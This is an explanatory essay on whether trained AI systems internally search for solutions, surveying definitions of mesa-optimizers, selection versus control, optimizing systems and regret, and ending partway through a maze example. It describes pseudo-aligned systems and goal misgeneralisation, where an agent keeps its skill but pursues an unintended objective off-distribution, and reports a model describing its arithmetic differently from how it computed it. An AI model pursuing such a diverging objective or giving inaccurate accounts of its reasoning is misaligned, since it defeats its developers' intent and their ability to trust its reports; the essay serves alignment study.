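# Do Trained AI Systems Search for Solutions? Definitions, and the Evidence from Behaviour Outside Training

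## Trained systems, search and the training distribution

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the outputs score well on many examples. Nobody specifies how the finished network should solve a problem. The network may run through possible answers and keep the best one, or it may reach an answer more directly, and its makers usually do not know which. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about whether trained networks search for solutions at all and how to find out.

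### Training as a search

A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the training algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. The program feeds in an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and compares the network's output with the right answer. A formula turns the difference into a single number, the loss. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, with more photographs, often for weeks. Where there is no right answer, as in a game, engineers use reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, a program awards a numerical reward, and the weights shift to make the actions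 that earned more reward more likely. When the developers stop training, the weights no longer change, and the network is a fixed function that they can run on new inputs.

Training is a search in the ordinary sense of the word. It has a space of candidates (every possible setting of the weights), a standard for scoring them (the loss or the reward), and a procedure that moves towards settings that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classes gradient descent as local search, because it only moves from one setting to a slightly better one nearby.

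The network this search produces need not do any searching of its own. Gradient descent may pass through a huge number of weight settings to find an image classifier with few errors, but the classifier just computes a label from the pixels. Similarly, a short set of rules gives perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network that has learned those rules never has to work out what would happen if it made a different move.

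Training optimises a language model to predict text, but that does not imply that the model itself optimises anything. People easily confuse the two levels, so it helps to have separate names for the training process and the *learned system*, the model whose behaviour that process produced.

Some systems search because people programmed them to. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 combined a trained network with a hand-written procedure that explored possible continuations move by move. Whether a network without such a hand-written procedure also searches is disputed. Gradient descent might have produced a search procedure in the network anyway, because a network that searches scores well.

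### Two drivers

Suppose two people live on the same street and drive to the same office every morning. One, the commuter, has made the trip for ten years and remembers the route: left at the church, over the bridge, right at the second light. The other, the map-reader, can't remember routes, so each morning she traces several on a map, estimates how long each would take and picks the fastest. The fastest is always the commuter's route over the bridge, so both drivers make the same turns. A passenger who recorded only the turns could not tell, even after a year, which driver was which.

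A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, here a turn for every junction. On ordinary mornings the drivers' policies give the same turns, though the drivers choose them differently. An *objective* is the standard used to score solutions. The map-reader's objective when she compares routes is the number of minutes to the office. The commuter doesn't use an objective while driving. An observer could accurately describe him as minimising his travel time, but the objective would then be part of the observer's description. He follows a *rule of thumb*, or heuristic, which links what he sees directly to what he does. The map-reader performs a *literal search*, which means she generates several candidates, evaluates each and takes one that scores well.

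Then one morning the bridge closes. The commuter turns left at the church as usual and reaches a barrier, while the map-reader rules out the bridge, compares the remaining routes and arrives ten minutes late.

The ordinary mornings correspond to the *training distribution*, the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which developers train a system. The closed bridge is *off-distribution*, meaning that it was absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. The closure distinguishes the two drivers only if it is new to the commuter and the map-reader knows about it. If the bridge closes every spring, the commuter will have memorised a detour too. If the map-reader doesn't know about the closure, she will stop at the same barrier as he does. Both conditions are much harder to check for a neural network, whose training data may include a sizeable part of the internet, than for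 a commuter.

After thirty years, a taxi driver has a habit for almost any road closure in the city. He gets his passengers to the office about as fast as the map-reader would, without comparing routes. His behaviour is an example of *functional search*, which is behaviour that matches, over a wide range of situations, what a search for some objective would return, whatever mechanism produces it.

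An input is off-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training examples, which takes more than being new. Tomorrow's ordinary drive will differ from every earlier one in its traffic and weather, but it comes from the same source. Machine-learning results called generalisation bounds limit how much worse a network can do on fresh examples than on its training examples, provided that both come independently from the same distribution. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, that this condition basically never holds in practice, because the date advances and things happen in the world that nobody could anticipate. Continuing to train the system while people use it helps less than one might think. Each new input arrives before any correction for it can, so the system's first response always depends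 on what earlier training happened to produce.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar items for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The map-reader qualifies because she searches a space of routes and judges them by a standard in her head. The commuter does not qualify, and neither does the taxi driver, however well he does.

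On this view, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs inside, not on which outputs follow which inputs. A bottle cap keeps water in, as it was designed to, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed it searched through possible ways to close a bottle.

Their names for the two levels have stuck. The training process is the *base optimizer* and its standard the *base objective*. If the learned system turns out to be an optimizer too, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of one level up), and the standard by which it compares its options is the *mesa-objective*. The term does not refer to a little agent lodged somewhere inside the network. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it runs happens to be a search. They write the relation between the levels as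 a pair of nested maximisations:

```
θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy and E for the expected score. The lower line describes the learned system, which, given its weights, finds the policy that does best by its own mesa-objective. This is an idealisation, since a real system would search imperfectly. The upper line describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best by the base objective. Because training scores only the policy, it can select any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour in training.

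The *behavioural objective* is similar to these notions but distinct from them. It is whatever the system appears to be optimising, as an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Everything has one, even a bottle cap, because an observer can always assign a score of 1 to exactly what the thing does and 0 to anything else. For non-optimizers, the objective may be as trivial as "behave like a bottle cap". So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some objective is no evidence that it searches.

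Hubinger defines optimizers by their internal workings, which are the part of a neural network that people understand least. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason about. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but replied that two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by search and the other by a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently elsewhere. Which network results depends on training's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to favour some kinds of network, such as simpler ones, over others that score equally well. To ask whether search is simple enough for training to favour it, one has to say what search looks like inside a network.

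That seems a fair reason for wanting a structural definition, but such a definition is hard to state and apply. The 2019 paper concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that with the tools of the time it would be hard to judge whether a given model was one. Its leading example is also open to dispute. The paper likens evolution to a base optimizer that selected organisms for reproductive success. In this comparison, plants carry out heuristics that evolution fixed in advance, while human brains plan, and plan for things other than reproduction, as when people decide not to have children. The post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that most human optimisation is implicit, so humans may not count as mesa-optimizers under a strict reading of the definition. Other researchers have used different criteria for what counts.

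### Why the mechanism matters for safety

Suppose engineers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward in every training maze. If the engineers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, wander without reaching anything, or travel efficiently to the red objects every time.

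Hubinger and colleagues, whose example this is, worry most about the agent that heads for the red objects. An agent that loses its skill as well as its purpose mostly just fails, but this one keeps its skill and uses it for something nobody asked for. The map-reader could go wrong in the same way. If she is really looking up the bakery next door to the office each morning, nobody will notice until the office moves. She will then still find a good route to the bakery, even when a bridge is closed. Because a system that searches can work out effective actions in situations it has never met, one with the wrong objective could be capable of harm there. Hubinger and colleagues call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it in some other situations. *Inner alignment* is the task of getting the two objectives to match,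 and *outer alignment* is the task of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers wanted. They also describe a separate danger, that a system might end up running a powerful search when its programmers never meant it to search.

Experimenters have since produced agents that remain skilled but pursue the wrong goal, a pattern known as goal misgeneralisation. This pattern alone does not show that the agents search.

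The argument depends on the assumption that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, one that pushes its behaviour in a consistent direction. According to a footnote in the paper, it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. If it is not necessary, a large enough stock of heuristics could head for red objects as steadily as a system that plans, and safety researchers would have to worry about functional search as much as literal search.

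*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) described all this as speculative and said that the systems of the day certainly contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that writing looks like search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube". A reasoning model proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and settles on the coffee bean, which is literally search, at least as written.

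What a model writes need not match what its network computes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, the company's own model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, and another determines its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers also set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes in advance, but found that it does. Whether such planning counts as search depends on how search is defined. The questions are therefore whether learned systems search or only act as if they do, and what evidence could distinguish the two.

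## How search, selection and control have been defined

Under one early definition, it makes no difference how a driver picks a route. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by its result. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, compares that number with the total, and expresses the ratio in bits:

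```
optimization power = log2( N / n )
N = number of possible outcomes
n = number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached
```

If the city has 1,024 possible routes to the office, a driver who takes the best one has an optimization power of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which scores 2 bits because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. The logarithm keeps the scores manageable when the odds are extreme, since even one in a trillion is only about 40 bits.

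The commuter and the map-reader both score 10 bits, though only one of them compared routes. A reader complained under the post that the formula has no term for the number of attempts, and that the score seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. The reader is right about the omission, since the formula measures success regardless of how many attempts it took.

The observer also has to supply a baseline and a ranking of outcomes. The baseline is how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. Treating all 1,024 routes as equally likely is one choice of baseline. If most large roads lead to the bridge, a driver who turned at random might end up on the best route one time in four, and the same trip would then count as 2 bits. The ranking also affects the result. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who supposes that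 somebody wanted exactly that string can credit them with 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring the supposed preference to predict later events better than a description without it. If a coin always lands heads, the claim that it wants to land heads fails this test, because it predicts nothing more than the claim that it always does.

Another reader pointed out that even a fairly high score can be evidence against an optimizer. If every optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was at work, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

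### Selection and control

The formula treats the possible outcomes as a given list. Some processes have such a list, but for others an observer has to imagine it. Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that these are two types of optimization that people had been confusing, and that Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer covered only one of them.

His model of a *selection process* is simulated annealing, an algorithm that improves a solution through many small random changes. The program searches in the literal sense, by constructing a candidate, getting a score for it, trying another, and finally returning one. It can construct any candidate in the space, and trying one does not change how good the others are. A bad candidate does no harm, because only the final output matters.

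A *control process* gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and moves its fins. Each movement affects both where the missile ends up and what it can still do, and it cannot make a thousand flights and keep the best. To say that it hit a small target, an observer has to compare the actual flight with hypothetical ones, such as flights with the fins locked or moving at random, and the number of bits depends on which ones the observer chooses. The scoring standard may also come from the observer, since nothing in the missile has to represent one.

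Systems range from inert objects to planners. A bottle cap has no sensors and almost no moving parts, and does one job predictably. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it by switching the heating on or off. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature, but a device could have so many sensors and corrections that no single part represents the target. Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this kind. They achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, but the 2019 definition excludes them along with bottle caps.

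The guided missile is a harder case for that definition. It may contain a simple model of the world that tracks the target's position, and a formula that turns this position into a steering command, though Demski says he is not sure how real missiles work. Such a missile would represent an objective internally and have a way of working out how to reach it, but would not compare alternatives. A chess program compares alternatives, but in the actual game it is a controller, since it cannot take a move back and any move may lose. It chooses each move by examining many hypothetical ones, which is selection. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build powerful controllers, but that things start to resemble agents somewhere before they contain a search.

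A controller that contains a search can be judged as a selector, by how good its choice is according to its own information, and as a controller, by the results it gets. If the map-reader's map is a year old and leaves out a new one-way street, she may select the best route on the map and still arrive late. A search can also contain a control problem. A search program must decide which candidate to evaluate next, and this is a control problem because the program cannot recover the computing time each evaluation uses.

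### Four criteria and their exceptions

Demski tried several ways to turn the contrast into a definition, and found exceptions to each.

He first distinguished selection from control by their feedback. A selection process can evaluate an option before committing to it, while a controller gets feedback only when it is too late to choose differently. As each evaluation takes more resources, a search can make fewer of them, until it has to output one option without evaluating any, which is control. But many searches have poor feedback. Gradient descent usually works from noisy estimates of the loss, and a chess program cannot calculate the true value of a move, so it relies on rough evaluations of the positions that follow. A thermostat is also still a controller if its thermometer is perfectly accurate.

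Another difference is that a controller's choices change its later options. The exception is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and no pull alters the odds of later pulls. Demski still regards it as a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses money on each pull and has to weigh learning about a machine they are unsure of against playing the one that has paid best so far.

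That suggests a distinction between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can perform terribly for a million steps as long as its final answer is good. An online algorithm has to perform acceptably throughout, as software must when customers are already using it. Demski calls this the best definition so far, but natural selection doesn't fit it. He considers it an obvious case of selection, yet it works online because every generation has to survive.

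His last proposal is that selection describes the inside of a process and control the outside. Saying that something selects means that it contains options, trials and evaluations, while saying that it controls describes only how well it performs. But one can look at anything both ways. People judge a training algorithm, which selects, from outside when they ask how well the finished network performs in the world, and they can look inside a controller for beliefs and plans. Perhaps, then, selection and control are two kinds of analysis, and a chess program is just something that both help to explain. He ended the essay still "somewhat confused" about the issue.

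A co-author of the 2019 paper liked the idea of two analyses, and assigned the paper's mesa-objective to the view from inside and its behavioural objective to the view from outside. The co-author also explained why the paper was limited to selection. On a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well by its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to simply stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and added that a purely behavioural definition would be better, since behaviour is what causes harm, but that the team had not managed to find one.

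One reader objected to the suggestion that control is what remains when search takes too much computation. If a hot tub is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and its owner wants 102, nobody needs to try out different ways of switching the heater on and off, because none will beat leaving it on until the water is warm. On this view, people search only until they understand how their actions affect the result. Demski's chess program is a good counterexample, since players still have to search even though the rules of chess are completely known. But the hot tub does show that a system can take the best possible action without comparing it with alternatives.

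### Searching a map

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) uses a pile of rocks to distinguish a search algorithm from the place where it runs. Someone has a reference weight and wants the heaviest rock that does not exceed it. They can search the territory by comparing rocks on a balance scale. They discard each rock that is heavier than the reference, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. Or they can search a map by weighing every rock once, typing the weights into a spreadsheet, and running the same comparisons on the numbers, but then they have to go back to the pile to find the winning rock.

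A map takes more work to make, but it can serve many searches. The spreadsheet can also give the lightest rock, or a set of rocks that add up to some total, and its owner can fill it in before knowing what anyone will ask. The balance needs fewer assumptions. A spreadsheet search goes wrong if the scale drifts, someone mistypes a number or the rocks lose their labels, but none of this affects the balance. Wentworth claims that this is usually the right distinction to draw where people are inclined to separate selection from control, because options that nobody takes can exist only in a model. His division treats evolution differently from Demski's, because evolution tries out actual organisms in the world.

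Some readers doubted that there was a real distinction. One said that a spreadsheet is a physical thing too, so the only difference is where the information is stored. That is true, but for a neural network the location matters in practice. A network that has to produce its answer in one go cannot try several answers on the world first. If it compares options at all, it compares internal representations of them, so any search it runs is a search in a map. Such a search is also no better than its map. Another reader gave the example of a spreadsheet of weights, which is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock.

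### What counts as search

The meaning of "search" came into dispute in August 2022, when Vendrov (2022) argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that training is unlikely to produce it, and readers asked what he meant. He meant a process that evaluates a number of candidates before it returns the best one, and he called a process more "search-like" the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples were gradient descent and A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. He wrote that such algorithms typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. His central example of something that does not search was the thermostat.

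On this scale, Vendrov called human reasoning "not very search-like", because people solving a hard problem may consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches through tens of thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, very likely doesn't search this way, though Vendrov considered it superhuman. He was less sure how to classify AlphaZero's network when it plays without the hand-written procedure that looks ahead. The network was trained to imitate the results of search, but he expected that it did not itself search.

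John Wentworth replied in the comments that he meant something else, and that he thought other people in AI did too. He defines a general search process as one that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. One way to do this is to list options and evaluate each one, which he calls brute force and considers wildly inefficient. Gradient descent gets nearly all its efficiency from calculating slopes, which show which way to move, while people get theirs largely from breaking problems into smaller ones.

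Vendrov answered with the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, adding the two equations gives 2x = 14, so x is 7 and y is 3. The method solves much larger systems in the same way, without trying values and checking how well they fit. Vendrov thought that Wentworth's description of search included this method, and it seemed strange to him to call it search. The method scores zero on Vendrov's own scale because it evaluates no candidates.

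Someone else objected that Wentworth's definition would cover every way of solving a problem, including lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes small tables, but the wording still allows a table large enough to handle a fairly broad class of problems. In a city with 1,000 junctions, a table of the best route from each junction to every other needs 999,000 entries. To cover the closure of any one of 2,000 roads, it needs about 2 billion more, and to cover any two closures at once, about 2 trillion more. Nobody could fill in a table that size in practice, so success on a broad class of problems usually indicates a method more compact than a table.

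A system can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. A program that can only find the heaviest rock in a pile, and does so by comparing every rock, searches in Vendrov's sense but not in Wentworth's. A general solver that calculates its answers directly searches only in Wentworth's sense. Vendrov began using Demski's word "selection" to avoid the confusion, but the two also disagreed on substance, since Wentworth maintained that the arguments about mesa-optimizers depend on his notion of search. Wentworth has a point about the danger, since a system that relies on heuristics might pursue a wrong goal as steadily as one that compares options. But a method that never considers more than one option is hard to fit under the 2019 definition.

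Wentworth's sense is also stricter than functional search in that it requires the process to take a goal as an input. If a driver always finds the fastest way to the office, whichever roads are closed, but cannot drive anywhere else, he is doing functional search. He is still not a general search process, because he does not take a destination as an input.

### Searching without complete candidates

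In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that the usual examples of search generate complete candidate solutions and evaluate them, but that people seldom search this way. They suggest counting bits of optimization, where finding one solution among 2^N candidates counts as N bits, and asking where those bits came from.

A plan that consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 possible versions. If the planner notices a constraint that settles 12 of the decisions, 256 versions remain. The constraint supplies 12 of the 20 bits needed to choose a plan before the planner compares any complete plans, and comparing the remaining versions supplies the other 8. Similarly, a chess player may look first for threats, because any good move has to deal with them. Someone planning a long journey knows they will have to book a flight and get to the airport, almost wherever they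 are going. In these examples, the planner is considering threats or obstacles rather than solutions to the original problem.

A change of representation can have the same effect. Strong chess players remember positions by grouping pieces into familiar patterns, such as a common arrangement of pawns. Their memory advantage over weaker players disappears when the pieces are in random positions, which suggests that their concepts leave out most possible arrangements. They then have fewer arrangements to consider, and a larger share of these are worth considering.

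If learned systems search in this way, an investigator who looks inside a network for a list of complete solutions may find none and wrongly conclude that it does not search. But the broader notion also makes it harder to say what evidence would show that a network was not searching, because constraints, subproblems and private concepts all count as things one can search over. NicholasKees and janus admit that they were still confused, and describe the post as an attempt to confuse others enough that they might help.

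### Solving afresh or answering from experience

Gauss-Jordan elimination evaluates no candidates, but it does work out the answer to the problem in front of it. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a line that puts it on the same side as tree search. A *direct* optimizer meets a new situation and computes the best response there and then. An *amortised* optimizer has learned, from a set of problems and their solutions, a function that leads straight from problem to solution, and applies that function to the new case. In simplified notation:

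```
direct:      answer(x) = argmax over a of U(a, x)

amortised:   φ* = argmin over φ of Σ loss( f_φ(x_i), a_i )
             answer(x) = f_φ*(x)
```

Here x is a problem, a is an answer, and U is the score of that answer. Each pair (x_i, a_i) is a problem and its known solution, and f_φ is a network with weights φ. The direct optimizer maximises U again for every x, while the amortised optimizer does its minimisation once, during training, and then only evaluates the network.

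"Amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large cost over many uses. Suppose that solving a problem afresh takes 1,000 units of computation, that training a network takes a million, and that the trained network then needs one unit per answer. After 1,001 problems the two methods have used almost the same amount of computation, and each further problem takes the network one unit instead of 1,000. The commuter's ten years of driving correspond to the network's training.

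With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, while an amortised one would make the best prediction it could from its examples of what solutions look like. If none of those examples was very good, the prediction would not be either. A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves needs only the rules and enough computation, while an amortised player has to see millions of games. Millidge infers that the two will also behave differently outside training. With enough computation, a direct optimizer may do things quite unlike anything it did before. An amortised optimizer's behaviour depends entirely on how well its learned function extends to new cases, and he expects that function to fail far from the training data.

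That inference is sound if the network is amortised, but the training method does not guarantee this. If the best way to predict solutions is to solve the problems, the learned function may contain a direct optimizer. Millidge describes a mesa-optimizer in this way, though he thought a powerful one would be hard to build within a single pass through the networks of the time, because they process information in a fixed number of steps.

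Many systems do both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched the tree of possible moves, using a trained network to suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position was. The map-reader probably does something similar, relying on habit to choose which roads to trace. People also seem to switch between the two, answering from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when it is new and they have the energy.

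### Recovering from a push

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* by its behaviour, without reference to its internal workings. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide set of starting states, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so a driver, the car and the roads are considered together.

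One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. Starting from a guess of 1, it calculates the slope there, which is −4, and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope's size, to 1.004. It repeats this step until the slope is almost flat, at about 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a value were overwritten partway through.

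Like most programs, Gauss-Jordan elimination is not an optimizing system, even though it can solve its problem perfectly. If someone changes 2x = 14 to 2x = 20 halfway through, the method returns x = 10 and y = 0, and no later step corrects the error. Flint himself says that every basin has an edge, and the square-root program also works only from some first guesses. He writes that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, but a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 100 overshoots by more at every step.

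Systems without minds can meet the definition. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from wherever one puts it. A tree qualifies because it grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch, even though no part of the tree optimizes the rest. A satellite does not qualify, because a nudge permanently changes its orbit. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, had used the bottle cap to challenge definitions like Yudkowsky's, under which keeping all the water in one small place might seem to count as optimization.

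The degree of optimization depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand. A barrier across the valley will stop a rolling ball, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot take the ball to the top of the hill instead, whereas no tiny change will make a ball rolling by itself end up somewhere else. This *retargetability* is close to Wentworth's requirement that a search process accept many objectives.

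Flint's definition is much less helpful for describing the inside of a network. An image classifier takes in widely varied pictures and narrows each one, layer by layer, to a single label. NicholasKees and janus point out that this looks like convergence on a small target, but that few people would call it the kind of internal optimization that worries them. Flint excludes a network that identifies faces from his category. His definition fits an agent in its surroundings, where one can push something and watch whether it recovers, but it doesn't specify what produces the recovery.

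### Whether an observer would copy the choice

In 2023 Demski returned to defining optimization from an outside observer's perspective, and to the problem of choosing a baseline. Suppose somebody is driving a friend to the airport. An onlooker cannot predict the turns but can confidently predict the arrival. To measure the optimization in bits, the onlooker needs the probability of reaching the airport without any optimization. Estimating that probability requires forgetting that the driver has a destination while remembering everything else about the city. Demski doubted that there was a general recipe for such selective forgetting. He proposed an alternative, *selection endorsement*, which uses the observer's actual beliefs.

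Call the observer Alice and the system Bob. Alice selection-endorses Bob as optimizing U if, supposing that she were optimizing U herself, learning Bob's choice would lead her to choose the same thing:

```
C_Alice( A ; U | "Bob chose a" ) = a
```

A is the set of options and U scores them. C_Alice is how Alice picks an option, given what she believes and how much she can calculate. The part after the vertical bar is what she has just learned. Suppose a map shows 1,024 routes and Alice has to name the shortest without time to compare them. If she would choose route 417 on hearing that Bob chose it, and the same holds for every other route, she sees him as minimising distance. The definition needs this limit on her time, because a perfect calculator would work out the shortest route and choose it whatever Bob chose. Demski dropped an earlier version for this reason, since it assumed a perfect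 maximiser.

When the score also depends on facts about the world, he uses the term *control endorsement*. Suppose only one of three roads is clear today, and Alice thinks each is equally likely to be clear. If she thinks Bob is right 80 per cent of the time, when he takes the second road she gives it a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, so she follows him. If she thinks he is right only 20 per cent of the time, she gives the others 0.4 each and takes one of them.

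Both notions are relative to the observer. A reader noted that a strong chess player would not copy a weaker one's moves, and so would fail to recognise the weaker player as optimizing. Another said that children are plainly agents, although adults do most things better. Demski answered by also judging from weaker standpoints, such as that of an observer with less time or information. He also hoped to rank systems by asking whose choice Alice would follow after learning both, but a reader showed that such a ranking can break down. In one example, Bob guesses a hidden coin flip and is wrong a quarter of the time, Carol is wrong one time in a hundred, and Dave says only whether Carol has failed. Alice follows Carol over Bob, and Bob over Dave. Between Carol and Dave, however, she goes against Carol whenever Dave reports a failure.

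Someone can endorse Bob's behaviour without knowing how Bob works. For example, a newcomer to the city would gladly copy either the commuter or the map-reader on an ordinary morning. The table below groups the definitions by whether they concern how a system works or what it achieves. Retargetable search is in the second group because Wentworth defines it by its inputs and outputs, although he expects a particular kind of mechanism to implement it.

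| Concerns | Definition | Something that qualifies | Something that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | The map-reader | The commuter |
| Mechanism | Selection (Demski) | Simulated annealing | A thermostat |
| Mechanism | Search in a map (Wentworth) | Comparing rocks in a spreadsheet | Comparing rocks on a balance |
| Mechanism | Search by number of candidates (Vendrov) | A* | Gauss-Jordan elimination |
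| Mechanism | Search over constraints (NicholasKees and janus) | Looking for threats before moves | Recalling a memorised answer |
| Mechanism | Direct optimization (Millidge) | Exploring the moves from the present position | A learned function from position to move |
| Function | Optimization power (Yudkowsky) | Any outcome that few others match | An outcome that most others match |
| Function | Control (Demski) | A heat-seeking missile | A program that can retry until its answer is good |
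| Function | General search (Wentworth) | A planner that accepts any destination | A method for one problem |
| Function | Optimizing system (Flint) | A ball in a valley | A satellite in orbit |
| Function | Selection endorsement (Demski, 2023) | A system whose choice the observer would copy | A system whose choice the observer would overrule |

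## Why familiar inputs cannot show whether a system searches

A good training score on a difficult task cannot by itself show that a network works its answers out. This follows from what a training score is, so it applies to any learning system, whether or not it is a neural network.

### What a training score leaves open

Two policies that choose the same action for every training input get the same training score, because the score depends on their actions and not on how they arrive at them. The score also puts no limit on what either policy does with any other input. If an agent has four possible moves and training left out ten situations, then 4^10 (1,048,576) policies make identical moves in training but differ from one another somewhere in those ten situations. They all get the same training score, though most would behave absurdly in the situations left out.

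Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the same point about weights. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on its inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights. One of their examples is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the partner's order is right, following it requires the same moves as visiting the spheres correctly. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though it could observe its penalties.

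Search and habit can produce the same actions, so even knowing what a system would do on every input would not show which mechanism it uses. Behaviour on familiar inputs therefore leaves open both how the system chooses its actions and what it would do on unfamiliar inputs. Testing it on unfamiliar inputs can show directly what it does there, but gives only indirect evidence about the mechanism, by making some mechanisms implausible.

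These gaps are easy to overlook when a system performs well. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) remark in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the behaviour of successful agents gives the impression that they have built a generalised representation.

### Measuring functional search by regret

Functional search means getting the results that a search would get, so one can measure it by how far a system falls short of the best result available. This shortfall is called *regret*:

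```
r(x) = max over a of U(a, x)  −  U(S(x), x)
```

Here x is a situation, a is anything the system could do in it, U is the score, and S(x) is what the system does. If the fastest way to the office takes 20 minutes this morning and a driver takes 23, the regret is 3 minutes. A system does functional search for U over a stated set of situations if its regret stays small across that set and the set includes situations it was not trained on, in which plausible rules of thumb would do badly. Without the last condition, the commuter would qualify because his regret is zero on ordinary mornings.

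Anyone who claims functional search therefore has to state the objective, the situations the claim covers, how small the regret is, and whether that figure is an average or a worst case. If an agent has zero regret in 990 mazes and a regret of 88 in each of ten others, its average regret is only 0.88, which hides the ten mazes that may be the most informative.

To use the formula, the experimenter has to know the best achievable score, which a simple program can calculate for a small maze but nobody can calculate for most chess positions. The best action may also depend on something the system could not have known, such as a bridge that closed five minutes ago. A fair test either gives the system that information or compares its score with the best score achievable without that information.

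Regret measures results, so a system may achieve low regret by literal search or in some other way. Some theorems about what a low-regret system must contain also start from regret.

### Four policies in one maze

Suppose engineers train agents in mazes on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. In every training maze, an agent that goes up wherever it can, and otherwise goes right, never meets a dead end. The maze on the left is a training maze. S is the start, C is the cheese, dots are open squares and # marks a wall.

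```
training maze        with two more walls

. . . . C            . . . # C
. # . # .            . # . # .
. # . . .            . # . . .
. # # # .            . # # # .
S . . . .            S . # . .
```

Four different policies could control the agent:

- The *table* stores a move for every combination of walls and position that came up in training. Where it has no entry, the agent stays put.
- The *rule* is to go up where the way is open, otherwise right, and to stop if both are closed.
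- The *corner search* compares routes to the top-right corner on an internal map of the maze and takes the shortest.
- The *cheese search* does the same for the square that contains the cheese.

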